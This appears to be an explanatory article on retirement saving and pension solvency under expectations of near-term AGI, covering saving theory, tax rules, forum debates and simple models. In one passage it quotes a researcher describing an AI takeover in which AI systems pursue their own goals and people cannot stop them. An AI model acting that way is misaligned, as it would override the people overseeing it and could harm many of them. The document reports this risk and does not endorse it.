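# Retirement saving and pension solvency if AGI is near

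## How people pay for old age, and why AGI raises a question about it

Retirement saving means setting aside part of one's pay while working to live on later. Since about 2023, people who work on artificial intelligence or worry about it have argued over whether saving for retirement still makes sense for them. Some expect artificial general intelligence within a few years and have stopped saving, because they think that by old age they will be either dead or so rich that savings will not matter. Others with similar expectations save as much as before, and a few save more. A related argument is about whether an AI boom would enable governments and pension funds to pay for pensions that now look underfunded.

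Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some writers use a less demanding definition, and others include physical work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The two could arrive years apart, since firms and hospitals take time to change how they work even when the technology is ready. A person has short timelines if they believe AGI will probably arrive within about ten years, whether they expect the result to be good or bad. This belief matters for saving because a 30-year-old American must wait almost thirty years for full access to a retirement account, long after someone with short timelines expects AGI to arrive.

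### Why people save

Most people earn for about forty years but have living expenses for much longer. The standard economic account of how they manage this is the life-cycle hypothesis, which Franco Modigliani and his student Richard Brumberg developed in the 1950s. As the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, summarizes it, people try to keep their consumption at roughly the same level throughout life. They borrow or sell assets when they are young or old and their income is low, and they save in their prime earning years. Their wealth therefore rises and then falls. Jappelli (2005), in *The life-cycle hypothesis, fiscal policy and social security*, describes the main motive for saving as supporting consumption "at the habitual standard during retirement". The economist Angus Deaton recalls in *Franco Modigliani and the life-cycle theory of consumption* (2005) that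 when scientists asked him whether economics had produced anything neither trivial nor obvious, he would cite Modigliani's work.

Economists call this even spreading of expenditure consumption smoothing. The reason to smooth is that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already spends a lot. A common way to write this down is logarithmic utility, where *c* is a year's spending and *u* is the wellbeing it brings:

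*u*(*c*) = ln *c*, so that one extra dollar adds about 1/*c*

Under this formula, doubling spending always adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $200,000 to $400,000. An extra dollar adds ten times as much wellbeing for someone spending $20,000 as for someone spending $200,000.

Ignoring interest, a worker who takes home $60,000 a year for forty years and then lives for twenty more can spend $40,000 every year by saving a third of take-home pay. If the worker saves only $10,000 a year, that leaves $50,000 a year to spend during the career and $20,000 a year in retirement. When the value of spending is measured by its logarithm, an extra dollar in retirement is worth two and a half times as much as one before it. The whole plan is equivalent to a steady $36,840 a year, about 8% worse than even spending. This loss is fairly mild, but it grows quickly as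 retirement income falls. Saving $2,500 a year leaves $5,000 a year in retirement, which makes the plan equivalent to about $25,500 a year, or 36% worse than even spending. With no retirement income at all, the formula gives minus infinity, though in practice public pensions and relatives usually keep spending above zero.

Interest strengthens the case for saving. At 4% a year after inflation, a dollar saved at age 35 buys a little over three dollars' worth of goods at 65.

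Saving for retirement assumes that the saver will be alive at 70, that she will be poorer then than now unless she saves, and that money will still buy what she wants. People who expect AGI soon doubt at least one of these assumptions. If AGI makes everyone rich, saving moves money from the poorer part of her life to the richer part, which makes her spending less even over her lifetime. If AGI kills everyone, she will never get to spend what she saved. But if she loses her job to AGI at 45 and survives no richer, she will have fewer earning years than she planned, so she has reason to save more now.

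### Where the money comes from

Old people live on personal savings, on funded pensions and on pay-as-you-go pensions, usually in some mixture, and AI could affect each differently.

The eventual value of personal savings depends on how much a person puts in and on the returns of the assets, mostly shares and bonds. A funded pension works on the same principle, but an institution collects the contributions, invests them, and pays pensions from the assets. In a defined-contribution plan, members get whatever their share of the assets is worth, so a 401(k), the American workplace account, is in effect personal savings arranged through an employer. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a set pension and has to make up any shortfall, so members depend on the employer staying solvent as well as on the markets.

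A pay-as-you-go pension system, such as US Social Security, gets most of its money from a tax on current workers' wages, and the government passes most of that tax straight on to retirees. The average pension the system can afford is the tax rate times the average wage times the number of workers per retiree. With a 12% tax and three workers per retiree, that is 36% of the average wage. The formula doesn't include share prices, so if they tripled while wages stayed the same, shareholders would be much better off but the wage tax would raise no more money.

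### The American account rules

The forum threads on AGI and retirement are mostly written for Americans who have a 401(k) or an individual retirement account (IRA), which people open without an employer. Both come in a pre-tax and a Roth version. Savers pay income tax on everything they withdraw from a pre-tax account, but not on what they put in. With a Roth account, they pay the tax before contributing. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Roth comparison chart*, they can then withdraw the money tax-free, including growth, if they have held the account for at least five years and are at least 59½, with exceptions for disability and death.

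The same age governs the penalty for early withdrawal. The IRS charges an additional 10% tax, on top of ordinary income tax, on money withdrawn before 59½ unless an exception applies. For IRAs, the 10% applies only to the taxable part of a withdrawal, according to the IRS's *Additional tax on early distributions from traditional and Roth IRAs*. Owners of a Roth IRA can therefore withdraw their own contributions at any age and owe nothing, because they have already paid tax on them. Growth withdrawn early is generally subject to both taxes. Each early withdrawal from a Roth 401(k) contains contributions and growth in proportion to their shares of the account, so savers who want the contributions first generally move the account into a Roth IRA after they leave the job.

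The figures below show how much this matters for $1,000 of pay put into an investment that then doubles. They assume a 24% income tax rate throughout and a 15% tax on capital gains, and they ignore tax on dividends.

| Account | Amount invested | In hand after 59½ | In hand if the owner empties the account earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax | $1,000 | $1,520 | $1,320 |
| Roth IRA | $760 | $1,520 | $1,262 |
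| Ordinary investment account | $760 | $1,406 | $1,406 |

Savers who wait get a tax advantage, but on these assumptions it becomes a loss for those who withdraw early. A saver who expects to need all their savings at 45 therefore has reason to care about the last column. They also have reason to care about the choice between pre-tax and Roth, which makes no difference to anyone who waits and whose tax rate stays the same.

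The 10% tax has many exceptions, but many are small. The IRS allows withdrawals of up to $5,000 per child for a birth or adoption, up to $10,000 from an IRA toward a first home, and up to $1,000 once a year for an emergency. It also exempts people with a total and permanent disability, and people who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 and draw on that employer's plan. A healthy 40-year-old who wants a large sum has fewer options. One is to take a series of "substantially equal payments", but the IRS ties their size to life expectancy, so each year's payment is a small share of the savings, and stopping the payments too soon reinstates the 10% tax. Another is to convert pre-tax money into a Roth IRA, pay income tax on it that year, and withdraw the converted sum without the 10% tax after five years.

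Employer contributions complicate the comparison. In the example in the IRS's *Matching contributions help you save more for retirement*, a firm adds 50 cents for every dollar a worker contributes, on contributions of up to 5% of salary. A worker earning $30,000 who contributes $1,200 gets another $600, while one who contributes $2,000 gets $750, because the firm matches only the first $1,500. A match of this size far outweighs the 10% penalty. The first worker would have $1,620 of the $1,800 left after the penalty and before income tax, compared with $1,200 before income tax if they had taken the pay. But some employers require a period of service before the match belongs to the worker, and many plans restrict what current employees can withdraw.

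The IRS also limits how much people can contribute each year. Stimson (2026), in *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027*, puts the 2027 limits at $25,500 for a 401(k) and $7,500 for an IRA, with higher limits for workers aged 50 and over. Pre-tax and Roth contributions to a 401(k) share one limit. High earners cannot contribute directly to a Roth IRA (for a single person, the IRS gives a 2024 income limit of $161,000), but a 401(k) has no income limit.

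British and Australian savers have much less early access to their retirement money than Americans do, so the argument that it is easy enough to reach in an emergency does not apply to them. The minimum age for drawing a UK pension is 55, rising to 57 on April 6, 2028, according to the *Pensions Tax Manual* from HMRC, the British tax authority. Anyone who withdraws money sooner faces a 40% charge, apart from exceptions for ill health and a few older entitlements. UK government guidance, *Pension schemes and unauthorised payments*, adds that the total usually reaches 55% if the saver takes a quarter or more of the pot in a year. Australians born since July 1964 must generally wait until they are 60 and retired, or until 65 if they keep working. The Australian Taxation Office's *Conditions of super release* describes earlier withdrawal as illegal except on limited grounds such as hardship or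 incapacity.

### Two separate questions

Whether a person should save is a separate question from whether a pension system will be able to pay. If AI-driven growth left Social Security with plenty of money, its benefits would still replace only part of a typical worker's pay, and anyone who wanted to live on more would need savings. If the growth instead went mostly to the owners of capital, and the tax on wages fell short, a 30-year-old with a large holding of shares might do very well, while one who had stopped saving and was counting on the public pension would be in trouble.

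The risk of extinction is a large part of why some individuals do not save, but it does nothing to help a pension system pay its pensioners in any future where they are alive. A worker can also raise or lower her contributions as the evidence about AI changes, whereas Social Security's tax rate and benefit formula change only when Congress passes a law.

### The discussion so far

Much of the debate about individual saving took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and on the EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. The general press covered the debate later.

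- 2023: Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published practical advice for people worried about the technology, including an answer on retirement saving.
- Later in 2023: a LessWrong post called "Rational Retirement Plans" asked people in their twenties to forties to reconsider saving for a distant old age.
- February 2024: Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, addressed people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect the world to change enormously.
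- March 2025: David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global catastrophes, proposed a rule of thumb on the EA Forum for adjusting savings to one's timelines.
- August 2025: Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, brought the subject to readers of *The Atlantic* through Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who each lead an AI safety organization.
- January 2026: Elon Musk told listeners of a technology podcast not to worry about putting money away for retirement, in remarks reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*.

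## The case for saving little or nothing

"Rational Retirement Plans", a 2023 LessWrong post, advised readers to plan for the next twenty years and no further. The post argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, will probably arrive within that time. If it turns out badly, nobody will be alive to spend their savings. If it turns out well, each dollar will buy so much that anyone can live like the wealthy, perhaps on a dollar a month, so having savings will make almost no difference.

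The usual objection is that the future may fall somewhere in between. Apart from that, some of these premises are much stronger than others.

### How close superintelligence is

The twenty-year premise looks much less bold now than it did in 2023. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In an interview a few days later, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thinks the risk of a takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

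Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are similarly alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers if it had to choose. Before this update, the most bullish of them gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

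Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), reports a median date of 2050 from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. It included superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated it most. Even 2050 is before an American who is 30 now reaches 59½, in about 2056. So the first premise is reasonable, though someone who accepts the panel's median should allow an even chance that AGI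 comes after 2050.

The second premise is nearly true by definition if "badly" means that everyone dies, but Christiano's warning also covers outcomes with survivors. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with an ordinary person no more able to stop them than to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, though not necessarily everyone. It's hard to see why AI systems that had taken over would honor the survivors' brokerage accounts, so savings may well be lost in that case too. But a 10% risk over the next year also leaves a 90% chance of still needing money for rent and other expenses when the year ends.

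### Whether money would stop mattering

The third premise depends on the writer's claim that happiness rises with income up to about $200,000 a year and then levels off. Commenters asked for a citation, and the research mostly contradicts the claim. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving at around $75,000 a year, although their overall rating of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth then used a phone app to ask some 33,000 working Americans at random moments how they felt, and reported in 2021 that mood kept rising well past $75,000. He and Kahneman reanalyzed the data in 2023, with Barbara Mellers mediating, and found that mood stopped improving only among roughly the least happy fifth, at about $100,000.

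The argument doesn't need a ceiling, though. In these studies wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so someone whose spending grows a hundredfold will get a hundredth as much wellbeing from an extra dollar. That makes savings nearly pointless for someone certain of becoming that rich.

Falling prices help only people who have money to spend. If prices fell a thousandfold, $10,000 in the bank would buy what $10 million buys today, but someone with no savings, wage or benefits would still have nothing. The third premise therefore depends on everyone having an income, and the writer does not say who would pay it.

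### Who has stopped, and why

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has spent years working on how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He told Wong in 2025 that he did not expect the world to be around. He still has the 401(k) from his old job at Google but has not added to it for about ten years (Gioino, 2026). When a podcast host asked him in 2026 about the odds that humans would be gone within ten years, he said it looked like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade".

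In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was not paying into his 401(k) because he thought catastrophes, such as a war fought with AI, were a substantial long-run risk. He said in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* that he wanted his money "to be more liquid". That is a reason to keep savings out of a retirement account, and it applies only to someone who has savings. By 2025 his reason had moved closer to "dead or rich". He told Wong that by the time he could draw on a retirement fund everything would be automated, "if we're around".

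Elon Musk predicts that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and that robots will eventually outnumber people. He expects the resulting abundance to give everyone a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez), so savings won't affect how well people live. Musk is the richest man in the world and loses nothing if he is wrong, but someone who takes his advice and doesn't save would lose out.

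Some people have applied the same reasoning to college savings. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon were not saving for their two children's college in 2023, because they did not expect the children to go. Sharon told Marketplace that they would take an extra, very expensive vacation.

It is hard to tell how many others have stopped. The best-known report is *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024), a memoir of growing worry about AI posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The title comes from a party in London in 2022, where an AI alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes wrote down this one man's account of his colleagues from memory, and the title overstates it. Several readers on the EA Forum replied that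 they still paid into their pensions. One joked that people who work on reducing catastrophic risks can think of their pensions as a performance bonus. But an Australian reader regretted every dollar in his retirement fund after seeing that month's new AI models, and another forum member had opted out of workplace pensions altogether.

Some people have cut back on saving without stopping. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 post *AI practical advice for the worried*, a 34-year-old with a healthy stock of assets planned to keep saving, but less than a few years earlier, and spend the difference now. Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two people to reply argued against stopping, and one of them had become more careful with money.

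### Stopping for a few years

A stronger argument came from gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, in the comments on Jeff Kaufman's 2024 post about retirement accounts. Gwern argued that people can reasonably stop saving even if AGI is uncertain, because they can start again later. Within five years the dates of many AGI predictions will have passed, and within ten it should be clear whether AI has stalled. If AGI kills everyone, people who stopped saving will at least have been able to enjoy their money. If AGI arrives and proves safe, they can start investing again at the beginning of what may be the greatest economic boom in history.

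Gwern also thinks that consumption smoothing gives optimists the least reason of all to save, since they expect their rich years to come later. On the logarithmic formula, a dollar saved is worth more than a dollar spent only if

*R* > *c*₂ / *c*₁

where *R* is what the dollar grows to, *c*₁ is yearly spending now and *c*₂ is yearly spending later. An optimist who expects to spend ten times as much after AGI should save only if the investment will grow more than tenfold.

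A pause in saving costs money, however. The figures below are for someone who plans to save $10,000 a year from age 30 to 65 and earns 4% a year after inflation.

| Plan | Savings at 65 | Yearly saving needed after the pause to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $737,000 | none extra |
| Saves nothing from 30 to 35 | $561,000 | $13,100 |
| Saves nothing from 30 to 40 | $416,000 | $17,700 |

A five-year pause in saving is a nuisance, but a well-paid person can make up for it and has had $50,000 to spend in the meantime. Gwern allowed five to ten years for the answer to become clear, and a ten-year pause costs much more than a five-year one.

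Employer matching makes pausing contributions even more expensive. Under the matching terms in the IRS's example, a worker earning $60,000 gives up $1,500 a year. Five years of missed matches would have grown to about $26,000 by age 65, and the employer will not pay them retroactively. The argument for stopping is weak when the match is this large, because it is worth more than the early-withdrawal penalty.

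The boom may not help latecomers as much as gwern expects, because investors buy ahead of growth they can see coming. Another participant in the 2024 thread noted that Nvidia's shares had risen twentyfold in five years. People who waited for proof that AI mattered missed that rise.

The more serious problem is that people need wages to start saving again. If AI stalls, those who stopped saving can resume, but they will face the sums in the table without an AI boom to help them catch up. If safe AGI arrives, there will be a boom, but they may have no pay to invest in it. Gwern based his argument on the nuclear strategists of the 1950s, whose desk skills would stay in demand into old age, unlike construction workers with bad backs. AGI would reverse that advantage, since by definition it can do nearly all desk work. Musk also expects white-collar jobs to go first.

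Gwern also suggested that people who expect very fast growth might borrow heavily and repay the debt if they survive. That is much riskier than pausing retirement saving, because they will still owe the money if AI progress stalls.

### The same reasoning in interest rates

Economists have used this logic to work out what markets expect. If people think they will soon be much richer, or dead, they want to spend now, so they save less and borrow more. Lenders can then charge more. With logarithmic utility, the interest rate after inflation should be roughly

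*r* = *ρ* + *g* + *δ*

where *ρ* is plain impatience, *g* is the expected yearly growth of spending and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1% and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone came to expect growth of 10% a year, it would be 11%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth would make it 13%. Both halves of "dead or rich" push the rate up, and in 2023 a group of economists argued on the EA Forum that low long-term rates showed markets were not expecting AGI within about thirty years.

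For an individual, the formula gives the return that would make saving worthwhile. Someone who expects AGI while most investors do not may need a return of 11% but be able to get only 4%, which is a good reason to save less. If investors came to share this view, rates would rise and savings would earn more, which would help gwern's late starters somewhat. One reader of the 2023 post thought it contradictory to tell believers both to spend their money and to bet on higher rates. Another replied that believers should spend down their savings before borrowing, and meanwhile keep the rest out of long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise.

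### The nuclear precedent

People have stopped saving in the past because they expected the world to end. In *AI practical advice for the worried*, Mowshowitz wrote that employees of RAND, the think tank that worked on American nuclear strategy, famously did not pay into their retirement accounts. A commenter looked for a source but could not find one.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalls in his book *The Doomsday Machine* that he and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department at RAND, both stayed out of its "extremely generous" retirement plan. They were in their late twenties and did not believe they had a chance of collecting. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the passage. Ellsberg lived to 92. Gwern replies that nobody has heard of a RAND analyst who ended up destitute, and that those who began saving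 in the 1960s still benefited from a long American boom. That is fair, but these were unusually employable people, and their survival does not show that the risk was small.

The economist Joel Slemrod looked for the same behavior in whole populations. In a 1986 paper he compared American private saving since the Second World War with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Saving tended to be lower when the clock was closer to midnight. In 1990 he compared about twenty countries, using polls on whether people expected a world war. The private saving rate was about four percentage points lower where the share of people who expected one was ten points higher. He and the political scientist Bruce Russett then studied survey answers from individual Americans, and reported in 1993 that people who thought nuclear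 war had become less likely were more inclined to save.

The results all point the same way, but each is open to doubt. The clock moves rarely and is set by a magazine's board, so it is a poor measure of what households fear. The twenty countries also differ in their pensions, taxes and age structures, any of which could account for differences in saving. The effect is also suspiciously large. If it held throughout, a country where half the people expected war would save twenty percentage points less of its income than one where nobody did. The individual survey avoids some of these problems, but it relies on what people say about their own saving, and those who felt hopeful about peace may also have felt hopeful about their finances.

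## The case for saving as before, or more

Ellsberg and Enthoven grew old in an ordinary and fairly prosperous America, which they had not planned for. "Dead or rich" also leaves out other futures, in all of which people with savings would do better than people without. AI progress could stall, or AI could keep improving while hospitals, courts and building firms take decades to adopt it, so that today's 30-year-olds retire into a world they recognize. AI could make the economy far richer while most of the gains go to people who already own shares, land and data centers. It could also take people's jobs years before any government starts paying them an income.

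A stall in AI progress looks less likely than it did in 2023, because AI has advanced so quickly since then. Not saving is still risky, though, because faster progress also makes it more likely that people will lose their jobs before governments are ready.

### Planning for the futures where savings count

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, has written that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He plans for this at work, because AI makes dangerous pathogens easier to design, but mostly ignores it in his personal life. He saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raises his children for roughly the world of the recent past. He reasons that if everyone ends up rich or dead, it won't matter much how wisely he saved or spent. His personal choices matter most if AI turns out to be only about as important as the internet, so he plans for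 that.

This is a good reason to give an ordinary future more weight than its probability alone would suggest, but it doesn't settle how much to save, because saving means giving something up in every future. A saver who skips a holiday at 35 has missed it whether or not the world ends when they are 45. One reader doubted that money would stop mattering if AI became very powerful. The reader suggested that money and influence at some crucial moment might decide whether a person lives for the next million years, which would be a reason to save more. The reader admitted to not living this way, partly because they expected AI to stall first.

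Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AGI would very likely kill everyone if people built it soon, but in 2023 he advised readers to save for retirement nearly as much as they otherwise would. He prefers to call this building up assets, because assets are useful in many futures, including some very strange ones where starting with capital matters a lot. He also thinks that if people spent the money now, they would enjoy it for perhaps a year and then find it empty, and they would still have bills to pay.

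Financial professionals gave Elon Musk a similar answer when he said that saving would soon be irrelevant. Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand investment firm Kernel Wealth, called this poor advice and a major risk for most people, in RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026). Olivia Mitchell, a Wharton professor, called it risky, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Anderson's firm makes money from people's savings, so his answer is no surprise. Schrager's rejection of the claim in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) is more telling, because she calls herself an AI optimist. Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, points out that cheaper services help less than Musk supposes, because people's finances depend more on their pay and their biggest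 bills. Housing is one of those bills, and AI can't make more land where people want to live.

### What a chance of doom does to a spending plan

A LessWrong commenter called lexande worked out how much a believer in doom loses by carrying on as normal. In the example, Alice has $5 million in savings and future pay, which she plans to spend at $100,000 a year for 50 years. She then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. Lexande measures her wellbeing by the base-10 logarithm of her spending and sets the zero point at $100 a year, so $100,000 counts as 3 units a year. If she changes nothing, her expected total is

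0.5 × 3 × 50 + 0.5 × 3 × 5 = 82.5

If she spends $550,000 a year until the danger passes, she will have $50,000 a year afterward, and the total falls to 79.4. Her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year until the danger passes and $91,000 a year afterward, which raises the total only to about 82.9.

The zero point is arbitrary, so it's hard to tell how small this gain is. In plainer terms, the best plan is worth as much to Alice as spending 3% more every year. Repeating the calculation for other chances of doom shows how confident of doom she has to be before a change is worth much.

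| Chance of doom in year five | Best yearly spending before | Best yearly spending after | Gain, as extra spending every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $122,000 | $98,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | $182,000 | $91,000 | 3% |
| 80% | $357,000 | $71,000 | 27% |
| 90% | $526,000 | $53,000 | 77% |

Lexande concluded that only very high confidence in very short timelines justifies a big change, and the table supports that. It also shows that even with an 80% chance of doom, Alice's best plan is to set aside almost two-thirds of the $5 million for the years after the danger. A reader replied to Annapurna that someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

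At 50%, though, the result is close to a tie, so Alice would lose little by either carrying on as before or spending somewhat more for five years. The case for carrying on is stronger because some of her $5 million is pay she hasn't earned yet. She might have to borrow to spend it early, and the interest could easily cost more than she gains.

### Denkenberger's rule

In 2025, David Denkenberger suggested a simple rule under which people save X% of what they normally would, where X% is their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they plan to retire. Someone who puts that chance at 50% would save half the usual amount. Denkenberger suspected that this was somewhat too little, and a simple model mostly supports his suspicion.

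Suppose a worker has 30 years of work ahead and then 25 years of retirement, with no interest and no state pension. With probability *p* she will need her savings, and otherwise they will be useless to her. With logarithmic utility, the best share of pay to save is

*s* = 25*p* / (30 + 25*p*)

Some people mind being poor in old age more than the logarithm implies. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithm. With a coefficient of 2, doubling a person's spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter instead of a half. For a worker with this coefficient, the square root of *p* replaces *p* in the formula.

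| Chance of needing savings | Denkenberger's rule | Best rate, logarithmic utility | Best rate, coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 23% | 29% | 37% |
| 20% | 9% | 14% | 27% |

The rule is slightly easier to remember, but it cuts saving too far because it takes money from a thin retirement and adds it to years when the worker is already living well. If she has an even chance of needing her savings, following the rule is equivalent to losing only about 1% of her spending under logarithmic utility, but about 10% if her coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2.

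The chance of needing savings also differs slightly from the chance Denkenberger asks for, because people might still need their savings after transformative AI arrives. He mentions futures with no public income, or with one too small to satisfy them. Someone might put the chance of transformative AI before retirement at 60% and think that a quarter of those futures would still leave her dependent on savings. Her chance of needing savings, *p*, is then 55%. She would save 31% of her pay under the model and 18% under the rule.

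The model's most important omission is the state pension. If a pension pays the worker a quarter of her take-home pay, her normal saving rate falls to 34%. With an even chance of needing savings, her best rate under logarithmic utility is then 15%, slightly below the rule's 17%. The cautious worker should still save more, at 24%. So the rule is much too low for people who are cautious or have no pension to rely on, and about right for others. The model also ignores interest and employer matching, and Denkenberger makes an exception for generous matches. It also assumes that the worker learns nothing about AI until the day she retires.

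Denkenberger suggests that readers give much of the freed money to good causes. He sees little reason to rush through a bucket list, because if AI turns out well, the items on it will become much easier and cheaper to do.

### Whether to lock the money up

Someone who decides to save can still keep the money out of a retirement account, as Dan Hendrycks did. Kaufman argued in 2024 that avoiding these accounts is often a mistake for Americans, because they can withdraw the money more easily than they think. He added that the accounts protect roughly the first $1.5 million from creditors in bankruptcy, and that means tests for public benefits generally don't count them. Those protections would help someone who had just lost a career to AI.

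A 41-year-old commenter called Kaufman's post "catastrophically wrong" because it used a Roth account as its example. Kaufman had written that savers could withdraw gains tax-free before age 59½ through a series of substantially equal payments. The commenter correctly replied that these payments avoid only the 10% penalty, so the saver still owes income tax on the gains. A top earner who withdraws Roth gains early can lose 47% of them to the 37% top income tax rate and the penalty. The top federal rate on gains in an ordinary account is 23.8%, so each dollar of gains there would be worth 44% more to this earner after tax.

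Kaufman answered with a less extreme example. A saver puts in $100,000 of pay, the investment grows 2.6-fold, and she then needs $152,000 in cash. At ordinary tax rates of 24% and 15%, he calculated that she would have about $16,000 left in an ordinary account and $7,000 in a Roth. She would have $46,000 left if she had used a pre-tax account and converted it to a Roth IRA five years earlier.

The critic thought 2.6-fold growth was far too low for someone who expects AGI and invests accordingly. After growth like Nvidia's, almost everything in the account is gains. If $1,000 of after-tax money grows tenfold and a top earner withdraws it all early, she gets $5,770 from a Roth IRA and $7,858 from an ordinary account. Lexande replied that someone that rich could live on a small part of the money and leave the rest invested. That is a good answer for people who only want to live on their savings,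 but a worse one for people who want to spend a fortune on influencing how AI turns out, as the critic suggested some might. Another participant, who worked at OpenAI, expected to donate large parts of his money within about three years.

The critic and lexande agreed that most people do better with a pre-tax 401(k), and the case for it is strongest if they lose their jobs to AI. Mowshowitz argued that savers can withdraw money from a retirement account in an emergency, and that it doesn't take many years for the tax advantage to outweigh the 10% penalty. That is too optimistic for someone who stays in the same tax bracket. With income taxed at 24% and capital gains at 15%, and ignoring tax on dividends, a pre-tax investment would have to grow about eightfold before an early withdrawal beat an ordinary account. But a saver who has lost her job may pay only 12% income tax on modest withdrawals,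 in which case the pre-tax account is better from the start, even after the penalty.

### Saving more because wages may end

If AGI replaces workers, income from savings could become the only income many people have. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people with little saved when AGI arrives may have no way to support themselves afterward. They think owners of capital may take a much larger share of national income even if many well-paid jobs remain. It isn't certain that wages will collapse. In the models in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the build-up of capital, and they may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate.

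Even a modest chance of permanent job loss has a large effect on how much to save. Take a 35-year-old who brings home $60,000 a year, plans to work until 65 and expects to live to 85. At 45 she finds out which future she is in. She may keep working as planned, she may lose her job for good, or AI may leave her dead or so rich that her savings don't matter. With logarithmic utility and no interest, these are the best shares of her pay to save between 35 and 45:

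| What she expects at 45 | If job loss leaves her with no other income | If it brings $10,000 a year in public support |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to keep working | 40% | 40% |
| 60% keeps working, 40% dead or rich | 12% | 12% |
| 90% keeps working, 10% loses job | 54% | 45% |
| 50% keeps working, 10% loses job, 40% dead or rich | 43% | 25% |

The second row is close to gwern's argument for pausing. If the only alternative to "dead or rich" is an ordinary career, she can save little now and catch up after 45. But a 10% chance of permanent job loss pushes her saving rate back above the normal 40%, because she couldn't catch up then. Even $10,000 a year of public support makes a big difference, so how much a person should save depends heavily on what she expects from her government.

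In late 2024, L Rudolf L, who writes about AI and society, made a widely read argument that capital will matter more after AGI. Money can't easily buy talent now, because good people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognize and often attached to their own projects. AI workers would have none of these drawbacks, and anyone could copy the best ones, so money would buy results more reliably than ever. People without capital would lose their main source of bargaining power, their work. States would also have less reason to look after these people, because skilled workers would no longer be needed to keep a state rich and strong. He doubts that redistribution would undo this, because large falls in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

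This is a better argument for worrying about society than for putting more into a 401(k), and Rudolf has said that personal saving was not his point. He thinks sufficiently strong AI could end material poverty even if only a few rich people cared to pay for it. Some of his readers concluded that saving for life after AGI is a bad strategy. One said the difference between owning a whole planet and owning half of one is small, while the difference between a nice house and a cheap apartment today is large. Others replied that money might buy a longer life or a better mind, and that people may never have enough of those.

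Among economists, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, makes the competition for capital explicit. In his model AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and each household receives a share of the AI workers' earnings according to its wealth at that moment:

share of AI labor ∝ (own wealth / average wealth)^*λ*

If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same share. If it is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. Maresca takes his arrival dates from published forecasts and assumes that productivity grows 30% a year afterward. With *λ* at 1, households initially save around 80% of economic output. With *λ* at 0, they save less than they otherwise would and run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be rich later.

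Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and expects real households to respond less. The model also assumes that wealth decides who gets the earnings, without explaining how. Its most useful result is that the race to save is a prisoner's dilemma. When everyone saves more to get ahead, nobody gets ahead, so they all give up spending for nothing. That is bad for a society of believers, but it wouldn't deter a single believer whose neighbors are saving as usual, because she would get ahead.

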